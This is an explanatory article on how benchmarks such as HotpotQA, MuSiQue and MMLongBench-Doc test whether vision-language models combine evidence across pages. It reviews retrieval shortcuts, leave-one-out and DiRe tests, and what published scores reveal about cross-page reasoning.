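# Testing whether vision-language models combine evidence across pages and documents

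## What it means to combine evidence, and how it is tested

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to answer questions about documents they don't want to read in full, such as annual reports, scientific papers, manuals and slide decks. Sometimes the model only has to find one sentence that contains the answer, but often it has to combine evidence from different places, such as a number in a table and a definition in a footnote forty pages later. Composition here means reaching an answer by using two or more pieces of evidence, none of which is enough alone.

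Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to test whether models combine evidence. They may intend a question to require two pages, but the score reflects only whether the answer was right, and there is usually more than one way to reach the right answer.

### How a document reaches the model

The model receives each page as an image, as extracted text, or as both. The text comes either from optical character recognition (OCR), which is software that recognises letters in a picture, or from the text layer that most digitally produced PDFs carry. *A Task-Centric Survey of Long-Document Visual Question Answering* (Tong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that turning a page into a string of words can break up tables and separate a label from the picture it belongs to, and that recognition errors carry through to the answer. Page images keep the layout,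 but the answer then depends on the resolution and on how well the model reads pictures.

For PDFs, the large commercial services give the model both an image of each page and its extracted text. Anthropic's developer documentation page *PDF support* describes this for the Claude models, with a limit of 600 pages per request, or 100 if the context window (the amount of input a model can take at once) is under a million tokens. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same combination of images and text, as does Google's *Document understanding* for Gemini models since Gemini 3. For Word and PowerPoint files, OpenAI's service passes on only the text, without the charts, and Google's reduces anything that is not a PDF to plain text. Saving a slide deck as a PDF can therefore change what it tests.

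The model may receive the whole file or only the few pages selected by a retriever, a component that ranks pages by how well they match the question and passes on the best *k*. In *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA*, Ak, Mohta and colleagues (2026) usually set *k* at five. They call the model that answers from the pages it receives the reader. They also test an agent, which chooses its own next step and can search the text, open a page or call up a single table before it answers. A search agent likewise issues queries, reads the results and decides what to look for next.

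### An invented example

Suppose a hypothetical food company publishes a 40-page annual report. A table on page 4 gives the year's sales by region code, in millions of euros: 41 for K1, 58 for K2 and 36 for K3. Nothing on that page explains the codes. A map on page 31 labels each region with its code, and the northern region is labelled K3. The question is what sales were in the northern region.

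The intended route has two hops, where a hop is one step of finding or deriving a fact needed for the answer. The model first finds on the map that the north is K3, then finds €36 million in the K3 row of the table. It has to read the map first, even though the map comes 27 pages after the table, because it can't choose the row otherwise. Both pages are needed, since the table alone leaves three candidates and the map shows no amounts of money.

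A model can write "€36 million" without combining any evidence if the summary on page 2 contains the sentence "Sales in the north came to €36 million". It only needs to match the words of the question against the words of the report. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (2019) documented this shortcut in text-only questions.

The question's wording may also reveal the answer. If the question had been "How low did sales sink in the northern region?", a model could pick the smallest figure in the table and ignore the map. If the codes had been N, S and W, a model could find the northern region's figure without the map or a hint in the question.

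The model may also answer from memory. If the report is public, the model's training data may include the figure, either in the report itself or in a newspaper article about it. *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark of image understanding, names leaks in the question text and remembered world knowledge as the two main reasons models can answer image questions without the image.

All of these are retrieval shortcuts, which reach the expected answer through one matching passage, a surface cue or memory, without combining evidence as the question's author intended. Using one matching passage is reasonable, and a person in a hurry would also take the answer from page 2. But a correct answer found this way is not evidence that the model could have answered if page 2 had not contained the information.

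### Chains and fan-outs

The invented question is a chain, in which one hop's result is needed to find the next. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) draw such questions as graphs in *MuSiQue*, a text-only dataset, with a node for every hop and an arrow wherever one hop relies critically on the output of another. "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" has two nodes and one arrow, since Sam Nujoma has to be identified before his successor can be. Trivedi and colleagues require that no hop in a good question can be answered without the results of the hops that lead to it, a condition they call connected reasoning. Larger graphs in the dataset branch and rejoin.

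In a fan-out question, the model gathers separate facts and then combines them. For example, a question might ask which of a company's three factories used the most water, when each factory's figure is on its own page. The model can look up the figures in any order, but missing one may make the answer wrong. The name comes from *FanOutQA* (Zhu, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), whose questions require a model to find a list of things and then consult a document about each. Finding the list first is a small chain, so chained and fan-out questions mix in practice. Other papers make much the same distinction under other names. *DTKG* (2025) has chained and parallel questions, and *SearchAtlas* (2026), an analysis of search agents, has sequential and parallel constraints.

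The distinction matters for retrieval because a fan-out question tends to name what it wants from each page, so a retriever can match each page to the question directly. In the chain, by contrast, page 4 does not contain the word "northern". In *CMDR*, Tanaka, Hasegawa and Nishida (2026) use the term indirect retrieval only for cases where a system needs other pages, called context pages, to work out which page holds the answer. Zhang, Zuo and Sun (2026) conclude in *Defining Page-Centric Visual Document Retrieval and Evaluating Existing Benchmarks* that good results on parallel retrieval do not necessarily indicate any ability at indirect retrieval.

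Both types can be cross-page, with evidence on different pages of one document, or cross-document, with evidence in different documents. If the company had published its map in a separate brochure, the chain would be the same but the search would be harder.

### The parts of a test

Gold pages are the pages that annotators mark as holding the evidence for an answer. In the example they are pages 4 and 31. Zhang and colleagues would call each of them partially relevant, and would call page 2, with its summary sentence, sufficient. An annotator who overlooks page 2 will label a one-page question as a two-page question. This is a real risk because in all but one of the 42 benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, people or models wrote the questions after looking at the source material, and only a few benchmarks included a later check of the whole collection for other pages with the needed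 evidence. Gold pages also make it possible to score the retriever on its own. The strict version of this score is complete-evidence recall, the share of questions for which every gold page is among the top *k* pages retrieved. A retriever that finds the map but not the table gets no credit for that question.

Distractors are passages that look relevant but do not contain the answer. Besides making a question harder, they can make it necessary to combine evidence. The rows for K1 and K2 make the map necessary, because if the table had only one row, a model could find the answer there without the map. Trivedi and colleagues list too few distractors as one cause of shortcuts.

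In the oracle condition, researchers give the model the gold evidence, so it does not have to search for it. The "evidence-provided" setting of Zhu and colleagues comes close, but it supplies whole Wikipedia articles, and the model must still find the right passage in each. Ak and colleagues also use "oracle" to mean a hindsight score that counts a question as correct if any one of several systems answered it correctly.

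A closed-book run gives the model the question and no document. *DatBench* (2026) runs models without the image and discards the questions they can still solve, with a higher threshold for multiple-choice questions because models can guess some of them correctly. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) treats a run without the image as isolating the model's reliance on the question's phrasing. But if *MMGist* is right about the two sources, such a run measures reliance on phrasing and memory together. It also can't detect when a model relies on the summary sentence, because that sentence is in the document.

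Grading the answers can also introduce errors. Plain string matching fails to match "two" with "2", or "1 trillion" with "1000 billion", so Zhu and colleagues added a language model as judge. But judges make errors too. When Ak and colleagues re-scored an earlier system with a benchmark's official scorer, its score was lower than the one a lenient judge had given it. The official scorer also gives zero to a correct answer inside a sentence of explanation, unless another model first extracts the short answer. *Found but Not Read* (Xia, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) checked its judge by having two authors grade 200 answers by hand.

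### What right and wrong answers show

A calculation by Trivedi and colleagues shows why final scores are hard to interpret. Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then answers a *k*-hop question by the intended route with probability at most *p*^*k*. It may also be able to skip straight to the last hop and be right with probability *r*, which does not shrink as hops are added. With *p* at 0.9 and three hops, the intended route works about 73% of the time, so a shortcut that works 80% of the time does better. A dataset therefore rewards combining hops only where *r* is below *p*^*k*.

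With the same numbers, a model that always takes the intended route still gets 27% of these questions wrong, because it makes a mistake on at least one hop. The figures are only an illustration, since real hops are hardly independent, but whether an answer is correct still does not show whether the model combined the evidence.

Suppose the model answers "€58 million" to the invented question. Several things may have happened:

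- **Search.** The retriever sent page 4 and left out page 31, and the reader guessed a row.
- **Locating.** Both pages arrived, but the model did not pick out the map among the other material.
- **Perception.** It found the map and misread K3 as K2.
- **Connection.** It read both pages correctly and still took the wrong row. Only this one is a failure of composition proper.

If a question asks for the difference between two regions, the model could also get the arithmetic wrong. On any question, an answer may also be marked wrong because the gold answer is incorrect or the judge made a mistake.

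To separate these causes, researchers change one thing and ask again. The simplest change is to remove a piece of evidence. Without page 31, a model that had relied on the map should fail or, better, reply that the report does not give the answer. If it still writes "€36 million", it probably did not need the map. A blind guess would also be right one time in three, so the test needs many questions. Trivedi and colleagues include such tests in their data by pairing answerable questions with versions that lack some of the supporting evidence. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) had already turned the idea into a formal test. Removing a page also makes the input shorter and therefore easier, so Xia and colleagues replace each removed page with another from the same document. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* instead adds documents that would lead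 a model that only matches words to a contradictory answer, while the original answer stays valid. In the example, the added document could be a page on a rival firm's northern sales.

Removing evidence mostly exposes correct answers that didn't depend on all of it. Wrong answers can be examined by giving the model only the evidence pages, as in the oracle condition. If the model fails on a full forty-page report but succeeds with pages 4 and 31 alone, it probably failed to find those pages, though the shorter input may also have made the task easier in other ways.

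Another option is to keep the evidence and change its form. Xia and colleagues ask each question twice, once with the retrieved page images and once with the same images plus text extracted from them. If the model answers correctly only with the added text, the evidence was already in the images and the model had failed to use it. They also crop the relevant block from the page and supply it as a separate image. How much a change of form can reveal depends on the evidence. Converting the invented map to text leaves only a few labels without their positions, so a model's failure on that text shows little.

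The last intervention is to grade the model's intermediate steps as well as its answer, by asking which code belongs to the north and which pages the answer rests on. The reason, according to Tong and colleagues, is that correct answers may mask unreliable judgments along the way. This is the most direct check, but also the most open to dispute. Zhu and colleagues had human-written sub-questions for every item but chose not to grade models against them, because there may be more than one valid way to break down a question. The steps a model writes also may not be the ones that produced its answer.

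### Why it matters to users

People who use such a system see the answer but rarely how the model reached it. Suppose an analyst has tried a model on a dozen published reports and found it dependable. If the model relied on summary sentences and what it memorized in training, she has little evidence that it will work on a confidential draft, which has no summary yet and was not in any model's training data. A model that answers from memory can also give last year's figure, which is easy to mistake for the current one.

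Sometimes the software passes only a PDF's text to the model, which then cannot combine it with evidence from the images. According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, the Claude app analyses charts and images in PDFs of up to 100 pages but processes only the text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages. OpenAI's *Visual Retrieval with PDFs FAQ* says that ChatGPT Enterprise uses visual retrieval for PDFs uploaded in a conversation but text-only retrieval for PDFs in project files. If the invented report had run to 140 pages, the Claude app would have dropped the picture on page 31 and kept at most its labels, but the model could still have chosen one of the three sales figures on page 4.

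## HotpotQA: multi-hop questions answered from one paragraph

Retrieval shortcuts were first well documented as a problem in text-only question answering. In SQuAD, a widely used dataset of the time, a model could answer most questions by matching them to one sentence in a single paragraph. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built HotpotQA to make models reason over two documents. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers wrote its 112,779 questions about Wikipedia articles, and it became a popular test of multi-hop question answering.

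### Writing the questions

Pilot studies showed that workers struggle to write a sensible question about two arbitrary paragraphs, so Yang and colleagues paired paragraphs through Wikipedia's hyperlinks. If the opening paragraph of one article links to another article, the subject of the second article can serve as a bridge between them. To answer their example, "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", the reader has to work out that this is Thom Yorke, then look up his birthday. Most bridge questions are chains like this one. The workers saw both paragraphs, wrote a question that was supposed to need both, and marked the sentences they had used.

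For about a quarter of the questions, workers compared two entities from the same list, for example by asking whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. These comparison questions are small fan-outs. Yang and colleagues noticed that some can be answered from one article, since anyone who reads that Iron Maiden is a British band can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" without looking up AC/DC. They therefore added yes/no questions that need both articles, such as whether the two bands come from the same country.

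They also sampled the work of their most productive workers and moved 18,089 mostly single-hop questions into the training data. The test sets exclude questions that their own model had answered correctly with high confidence. In a sample of 100 questions from the development and test sets, they judged that about 6% could be answered from one paragraph.

In the distractor setting, the model receives the two gold paragraphs and eight distractors. A search program picks the distractors by tf-idf, a measure of shared wording that gives rare words more weight. In the harder "full wiki" setting, the model must search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. The main score is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, so "Barack Obama" scores 80 out of 100 when the expected answer is "President Barack Obama".

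Yang and colleagues' model scored 58.3 with distractors and 34.4 on the full wiki. Bridge questions accounted for most of the fall, dropping from 59.1 to 30.4, while comparison questions dropped only from 55.1 to 50.7. Comparison questions, like other fan-outs, usually name what the retriever has to find.

### The 2019 audit

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that could not combine paragraphs and ran it on HotpotQA. The model used BERT, a language model from 2018, to read the question with each of ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it produced a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then returned the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score.

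This model scored 67.1 on the validation set. The best system on the public leaderboard in March 2019, which could use all ten paragraphs together, scored 69.8 on the hidden test set.

One question shows how a model can answer from a single paragraph. It asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protects. According to one gold paragraph, the reserve protects bonobos, and according to the other, people formerly called the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee. The search program picked distractors that shared words with the question, so they describe other reserves, a national park, some islands and a French commune. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a model can take the answer from it without using the paragraph about the reserve.

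People can do this too. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions, each with the gold paragraph that contained the answer and eight distractors, but without the other gold paragraph. The students scored 82.1, against 87.4 for another group that saw all ten paragraphs.

Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the distractors into account. They excluded 4 with wrong or ambiguous answers.

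| Kind of question | Share | Example, reworded | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 27% | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? | Both paragraphs, because the distractors mention other universities |
| Weak distractors | 35% | Which government post did the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* hold? | One paragraph, because only one actress in the ten held a government post |
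| Redundant evidence | 26% | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? | One paragraph, because the company had only one founder |
| Single-hop | 8% | When did Poison release the album *Shut Up, Make Love*? | One sentence |

So 69% of the bridge questions needed only one hop, whereas Yang and colleagues had estimated 6% for all questions. The distractors explain much of the difference but not all of it, since the last two rows of the table add up to 34% and would be single-hop with any distractors. I think the rest comes from different standards for when a question needs a paragraph. One of Yang and colleagues' own examples of a multi-hop question asks which former Pittsburgh Pirate had the nickname "The Cobra". Fully verifying the answer means checking both that Dave Parker played for the Pirates and that he had the nickname, but a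 reader can find the answer from the nickname alone.

The model could often answer even without the full question. It still scored 52.1 when Min and colleagues cut each question down to five words, starting from the question word. The question about the bonobo, for example, became "What is the former name".

Comparison questions were harder to answer from one paragraph. The one-paragraph model was near chance on those that clearly require both paragraphs, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. It scored highest, at 70.5, on questions such as which of two writers was from England. These have the same flaw as the question about Iron Maiden.

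The obvious fix is better distractors. From 50 candidate paragraphs per question, Min and colleagues chose the eight that their model rated most likely to contain the answer. The model's score fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but recovered to 60.1 after they trained it on distractors chosen in the same way. The new distractors had mostly exploited patterns in how one trained model answered, and retraining changed those patterns.

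The one-paragraph model scored only about 38 when searching all of Wikipedia, but that doesn't by itself show that this setting is a stronger test, because much of the low score came from failed search. With 500 retrieved paragraphs the model scored 39.1, and when Min and colleagues added the two gold paragraphs to those 500, it scored 53.1.

### The DiRe test

The audit showed that a model can do well on HotpotQA without combining paragraphs. It did not show how much models that read all ten paragraphs combine them. In 2020, Trivedi and colleagues proposed DiRe (short for "disconnected reasoning"), a test that works on any model as long as annotators have marked the supporting facts.

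Their example asks, in effect, which country became independent when the Cold War began. One supporting paragraph dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another says that India became independent in 1947. The test goes as follows:

1. Remove the Cold War paragraph, leave everything else in place, and ask the question. Only one remaining paragraph mentions a country's independence with a date, so a model can answer "India" with high confidence.
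2. Put that paragraph back, remove the one about India, and ask again. The model now has the year but not the country, and whatever it answers should come with less confidence.
3. Keep the more confident of the two answers. This is the "trivial combination", since neither run had access to the other's evidence.
4. Compare the result with the model's answer to the complete question. If both are right, the model could have earned its credit without connecting the two facts. For partly correct answers, the lower of the two F1 scores counts as disconnected.

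If the ten paragraphs had also included one about Ghana's independence in 1957, the model would have had two candidates in the first run and could have picked the right one only by luck.

When a question has more than two supporting facts, Trivedi and colleagues try every way of dividing them into two groups, which gives 2^(*n*−1) − 1 divisions for *n* facts. They count the answer as disconnected if any division succeeds. They apply the same idea to identifying the supporting facts, where the trivial combination is to pool the facts found in the two runs.

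XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only an estimated 17.5 of those points came from connecting facts. A much simpler and older model got roughly as many points from connecting facts. On a stricter score that also requires the right supporting paragraphs, XLNet was 14 points ahead of the older model, but only 3 of those points came from connecting facts. Most of the apparent progress in multi-hop reasoning therefore came from models getting better at finding answers without it.

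To check the test, Trivedi and colleagues ran it on a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. As expected, the model's disconnected score was nearly identical to its full score. Because models might behave oddly on incomplete inputs, they also repeated the main test after a little training on such inputs, and the results hardly changed.

I would still read the 17.5 with some care, because a model that can find India without the Cold War paragraph may still use that paragraph when it is there. The other 54.4 points are therefore better described as giving no evidence of connection. Trivedi and colleagues also point out that a model may already know when the Cold War began. It can then properly connect that date to India's independence, but the test will wrongly count this as disconnected.

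Their remedy was to ask about the evidence as well as the answer. Each question appears in three versions, one with both supporting paragraphs and two with one of them missing. The model must identify which versions contain enough information, and it gets no credit for the question if it makes a single mistake. XLNet, trained specifically to answer by disconnected reasoning, could score 59.8 on the original dataset and 40.7 on this one. The lower score is an improvement, but it is still high for a method that never connects information across the supporting paragraphs.

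### MuSiQue: starting from single hops

HotpotQA's workers wrote whole questions, and researchers discovered the shortcuts afterwards. For MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues instead started with single-hop questions from five existing datasets and linked two whenever the answer to the first was a named entity that appeared in the second. For example, the answer to "At what location did Billy Giles die?" is Belfast, the next question is which part of the UK Belfast is in, and the third is what currency Northern Ireland uses. Workers then turned such chains into one natural question, in this case what currency people use where Billy Giles died.

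A model can sometimes answer linked questions without using the link, so Trivedi and colleagues applied two filters before writing the combined questions. The first gave a model the opening question of a pair without any paragraphs. If the model's answers were close enough to the right one, they dropped the question, since a model could skip that hop by memory or guesswork. The second gave a model the later question with the linking entity blanked out, along with the gold paragraph and nine distractors. If the model could still find the answer, the first hop was unnecessary.

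The first filter kept 74.5% of the opening questions, while the second kept only 26.5% of the later ones. One HotpotQA question that would have failed asks about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A model can answer it without identifying the author, Kurt Vonnegut, because the paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel.

MuSiQue has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. With equal amounts of training data, a one-paragraph model scored 64.8 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. To measure the effect of the filters, Trivedi and colleagues also built a version without them. On that version, a one-paragraph model scored 59.2, and a model that read all the paragraphs scored only 1.4 points higher, at 60.6. With the filters, the model that read all the paragraphs scored 42.3, about ten points ahead of the one-paragraph model. I think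 this gap is better evidence than the low scores that MuSiQue requires combining paragraphs, because a dataset can be hard for other reasons.

Trivedi and colleagues also made sure that the training and test questions shared no single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph. With an ordinary random split, the one-paragraph model scored 85.1, and a model given no question scored 69.5. They drew the distractors from paragraphs that supported other single-hop questions, so that a model could not recognise the gold paragraphs by their general character. A model given no question identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 67.6 on HotpotQA and zero on MuSiQue.

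Models answering from memory have become a larger problem since then. *GRASP* (2026), a study of search over multi-hop questions, describes HotpotQA as increasingly seen as nearly solved. A Gemini model scored competitively on it without being given any paragraphs, though it scored much lower on MuSiQue under the same condition. Changing the distractors can't prevent this, because the model can answer without reading the paragraphs.

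### From paragraphs to images and pages

*WebQA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) extended multi-hop questions to photographs. Workers saw six related images and wrote questions that needed one or two of them. For example, one worker asked at which of two festivals, one in Austria and one in Japan, a castle is visible in the background. Other workers then checked whether the sources for each question overlapped or could replace one another. By this check, 44% of the image questions and 99% of the text questions needed at least two sources.

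However, a person's check that two photographs contain different information does not show that a model must look at either. Chang and colleagues tested GPT-3, a text-only model that received captions and tags in place of the images. On image questions that offer a choice, like the one about the castle, it scored 70.1 both with the question alone and with the correct sources added. On text questions, the sources raised its score from 42.8 to 74.8. Poor captions, which may have left out the castle, probably explain some of this contrast.

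Newer pipelines test whether a question needs all its evidence by removing some of it and asking a model again. *InSight-doc* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to produce training data for a model that zooms in on document pages. For one part of the data, a model receives two to four figures or tables from a scientific paper and writes a question that should need all of them. A second pass answers the question several times with all the evidence visible and rejects the question if the answer is unstable. It then removes one group of evidence at a time (leave-one-out) and keeps the question only if the answer fails or becomes uncertain each time.

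The question about the invented annual report would pass leave-one-out, since neither the map nor the table is enough alone. But the sentence on page 2 reveals the answer, and leave-one-out can't detect this if page 2 is not part of the proposed evidence. Li and colleagues check for such leaks separately by masking the proposed evidence in the complete PDF and testing whether the answer is still recoverable.

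Some pipelines rely on a model's judgment instead. In the benchmark that accompanies *DocSkill* (2026), one model is told to write questions that no single page can answer, and an evaluator scores each question for "cross-page necessity". This resembles the workers' check in WebQA. Leave-one-out gives more direct evidence, though only for one reader, because it tests how that reader does without the page rather than relying on a judgment of what a reader would need.

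### What the filters miss

The result of leave-one-out depends on which model answers the questions. If that model fails without the map, a stronger one may still succeed because it remembers the report or guesses better. MuSiQue gives a rough idea of how often this happens. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated their second filter on the finished validation set, using models trained on the finished data, only 79.0% of the later questions passed. About a fifth had a shortcut that the original filter models had not found.

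WebQA had a similar difficulty. Its test set includes yes/no and choice questions that Chang and colleagues selected because their trained models consistently got them wrong. GPT-3, which was not one of those models, still scored 70.1 on the choice questions without any sources.

A filter model can also fail just because its input has changed, so Xia and colleagues replace each page they remove with another. *REALHOP* (2026) instead includes a control that deletes a similar amount of background text and keeps the evidence. If the answer changes in the control too, the missing evidence may not be the cause.

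Repeated evidence causes the opposite error. *Jevidence* (2026), a method for marking the evidence behind a model's decision, compares leave-one-out with passages that people marked. Leave-one-out failed when the evidence was redundant, when it also appeared outside the marked passages, or when the model did not need the document. If the annual report printed its map twice and both copies were in the proposed evidence, removing either copy would change nothing, and the filter would discard a question that does require a map and a table. Real reports often repeat information, so a strict filter may favour documents with unusually little repetition. Checking for copies is even harder when the evidence lies in separate documents, as in DocHop-QA.

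Leave-one-out doesn't show that the pieces of evidence are related, either. Li and colleagues also make compound items, in which part (a) is one existing question and part (b) is another. Such an item could pass leave-one-out because removing the page for either part would make the full answer fail. Yet a model can answer each part separately and write the answers side by side. DiRe was designed to detect that kind of trivial combination.

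The size of the removed piece also matters. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) makes some questions from a long-document benchmark unanswerable by hiding half of their evidence pages and cropping the rest at the midpoint. This is a reasonable test of whether a model declines to answer, but because every evidence page is damaged, a refusal doesn't show which page the model needed. Even removing a single page takes away a figure and its caption together, so the test can't show which of the two the answer came from.

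## MMLongBench-Doc: what a score on long documents contains

MMLongBench-Doc is the long-document benchmark that developers report most often. *MMLONGBENCH-DOC* (Ma, Zang and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,082 questions about 135 PDFs, which average 47.5 pages and are mostly reports, academic papers, brochures and guidelines. Developers usually quote one number, the percentage of questions a model got right. Only a third of the questions need more than one page, so this percentage does not isolate how well a model combines evidence across a long document.

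### The questions

Of the 1,082 questions, 494 (45.7%) have their evidence on a single page and 365 (33.7%) are cross-page. The other 223 (20.6%) are unanswerable because the document does not contain the answer, and the model should say so. More than a quarter of the cross-page questions have at least three gold pages.

Some of the documents came from older datasets with 425 questions attached. Ten of the paper's authors checked these questions for six faults, including a "potential shortcut", and removed 46.1% of them and revised another 32.2%. They then wrote new questions, focusing more on cross-page and unanswerable ones because the older questions were mostly about text on one page.

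Ma and colleagues also ran GPT-4o on every question without the documents and removed 94 that it answered correctly. They then ran it with the documents and sent the questions where its answers disagreed with the answer key back to the annotators, who found and corrected faulty annotations in 13.8% of the samples.

A newer model may have memorized more than GPT-4o had in 2024. None of the checks removed one gold page at a time, so a cross-page question could still be answerable from a single page if that page contains a sentence like the one on page 2 of the invented annual report.

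### The score without any cross-page answers

A system that answered all 494 single-page questions correctly, recognised all 223 unanswerable ones, and got every cross-page question wrong would score 66.3% (717 of 1,082). No real system behaves like this, but the best published scores are not far from that figure. Ma and colleagues' human experts scored 65.8% on the 238 questions they answered.

The same calculation gives very different results for other multi-page benchmarks. The page counts and shares below come from Ma and colleagues, except those for LongDocURL, which come from *VLD-RAG* (Kim, 2026).

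| Benchmark | Average pages | Cross-page questions | Highest score with no cross-page answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP-DocVQA | 8.3 | none | 100% |
| SlideVQA | 20.0 | 13–14% | 86–87% |
| MMLongBench-Doc | 47.5 | 33.7% | 66.3% |
| LongDocURL | 85.6 | 52.9% | 47.1% |

MP-DocVQA takes an older set of questions about single pages and adds more pages from the same document. A model has to find the right page but never has to combine it with another. The best systems now score around 88% (Llabrés, Serra Ortega and colleagues, 2026, *ICDAR2026 Competition on Multimodal Reasoning over Documents in Multiple Domains*), which is good evidence that they can search and read, but not that they can combine information across pages.

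SlideVQA builds its cross-page questions in the style of HotpotQA, by linking slides that mention the same entity. Ma and colleagues point out that a single slide deck contains few such links and that the resulting questions have significant shortcuts, so some of them can be answered from one slide. If so, a system that uses only one slide per question could score above 87%. The 66.3% for MMLongBench-Doc could be too low for the same reason.

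LongDocURL has 2,325 questions about 396 documents, and more than half of the questions need information from several pages. Some ask the model to extract or calculate something, and others ask it to locate an element, such as a table or heading, through its relation to another element. A system must answer some questions labelled multi-page correctly to score above 47.1%, whereas on MMLongBench-Doc it could score 60% without answering any such questions correctly.

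### Scores at launch

Ma and colleagues gave 14 vision-language models the documents as page images. These are the results, in percent, for the four commercial models:

| Model (2024) | Single-page | Cross-page | Unanswerable | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 41.5 | 20.2 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4V | 36.4 | 27.0 | 31.2 | 32.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.1 | 11.1 | 69.2 | 28.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 25.6 | 13.8 | 7.6 | 17.4 |

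All four models scored 9 to 13 points lower on cross-page questions than on single-page ones. Ma and colleagues write that every model showed this pattern, but in their results four other models, all weak and open, did slightly better on cross-page questions. Those models scored between 4% and 7% on both types, which is probably too low for the difference to mean anything.

The unanswerable questions greatly affected the totals. A program that replied "not answerable" to everything would have scored 20.6%, more than Claude 3 Opus and all ten open models. About half of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 28.2 points came from declining to answer. Ma and colleagues therefore also report an F1 score that balances answerable against unanswerable questions. On that measure, Gemini falls to 20.6 while GPT-4o rises from 42.8 to 44.9. Later papers quote either measure, so both numbers appear as GPT-4o's launch result.

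In an oracle condition, three models received only the pages containing the evidence for 820 answerable questions. GPT-4o gained about 10 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 20 but still reached only about 40%, so much of its difficulty was in finding the right pages, but it also had trouble reading them. Ma and colleagues also sorted 72 of GPT-4o's errors by hand. Most came from inventing evidence or misreading visual content, though a noticeable share came from incomplete evidence on cross-page questions.

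### From 43% to 72%

GPT-4.1 led the official MMLongBench-Doc leaderboard in July 2025 with 49.7%. By August 2026 the leaderboard listed 19 models, and the best score was 61.9%.

*DocFS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, November 2026) reported higher scores. It tested whole-document reading separately from systems that search the document, which is important because the two kinds of score often appear side by side. For whole-document reading, the model received every page as an image, along with OCR text. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 66.6% this way, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 63.3%. *DocFS* also lists a score of 63.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, taken from an earlier paper.

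Better models explain only part of the rise from GPT-4o's 42.8%, since GPT-4o had only the images. Xia and colleagues used this benchmark to test how much added text helps.

DocFS is an agent that treats a document as a folder of files. Software first splits the PDF into nested folders that follow its sections, with separate files for text, tables and figures. It also adds index files, written descriptions of the images, and "relation files" that record which sections, tables and figures belong together. The agent can then list a folder, search all files for a keyword, open a file, or check the original PDF page.

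Zhang and colleagues trace one question that requires a chain of steps, much like the invented question about region K3. The agent has to learn from a colour-coded figure that blue stands for conscientiousness, then use that to read a table in the next section.

With Qwen3.5-Plus, DocFS scored 71.6% and DocLens, the strongest earlier system in the comparison, scored 68.7%, a difference of about 31 questions. *DocLens* (Li and Zhu, 2026) describes one module that locates evidence by page and element and another that samples several answers and adjudicates between them.

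The main results in *DocFS* give a separate score for unanswerable questions but do not split the rest into single-page and cross-page. The shares from 2024 make it possible to work out a little more. If *S*, *C* and *U* are the scores on single-page, cross-page and unanswerable questions, the overall score is

0.457*S* + 0.337*C* + 0.206*U*.

For Qwen3.5-Plus reading whole documents, the overall score is 66.6 and *U* is 63.7. The unanswerable questions therefore contribute 13.1 points and the answerable ones 53.5. Answering all the single-page questions correctly would contribute only 45.7 points. At least 7.8 points must therefore come from cross-page questions, so *C* is at least 7.8 / 0.337, or about 23%.

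| Model and method | Unanswerable | All questions | Answerable (calculated) | Cross-page, at least (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus, whole document | 63.7 | 66.6 | 67 | 23 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, DocLens | 75.4 | 68.7 | 67 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, DocFS | 73.7 | 71.6 | 71 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whole document | 59.8 | 63.3 | 64 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DocLens | 74.1 | 67.8 | 66 | 20 |
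| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DocFS | 76.3 | 69.7 | 68 | 25 |

The last column gives the lowest possible cross-page scores, and the true scores are almost certainly much higher. For GPT-4o in 2024, the same method gives a minimum of zero, but its actual cross-page score was 41.5%. If Qwen3.5-Plus had the same 13-point gap between single-page and cross-page questions as GPT-4o, it would score about 60% on cross-page questions when reading whole documents. That is a guess based on an older model, and the overall score alone is compatible with any cross-page score from 23% upwards.

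The other calculated column is more informative. With Qwen3.5-Plus, DocLens scored 2.1 points more than whole-document reading, but all of that gain came from unanswerable questions. DocFS improved on answerable questions by nearly 4 percentage points with either model, but better refusals of unanswerable questions account for about two-fifths of its overall gain with Qwen3.5-Plus and just over half with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

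Refusing more often is useful if the model can detect when evidence is missing, but it can also result from poor search. A system that doesn't find the right page may report that the document gives no answer. MHier-RAG, an older retrieval pipeline in the same comparison, scored 76.2% on unanswerable questions but only 52.3% overall.

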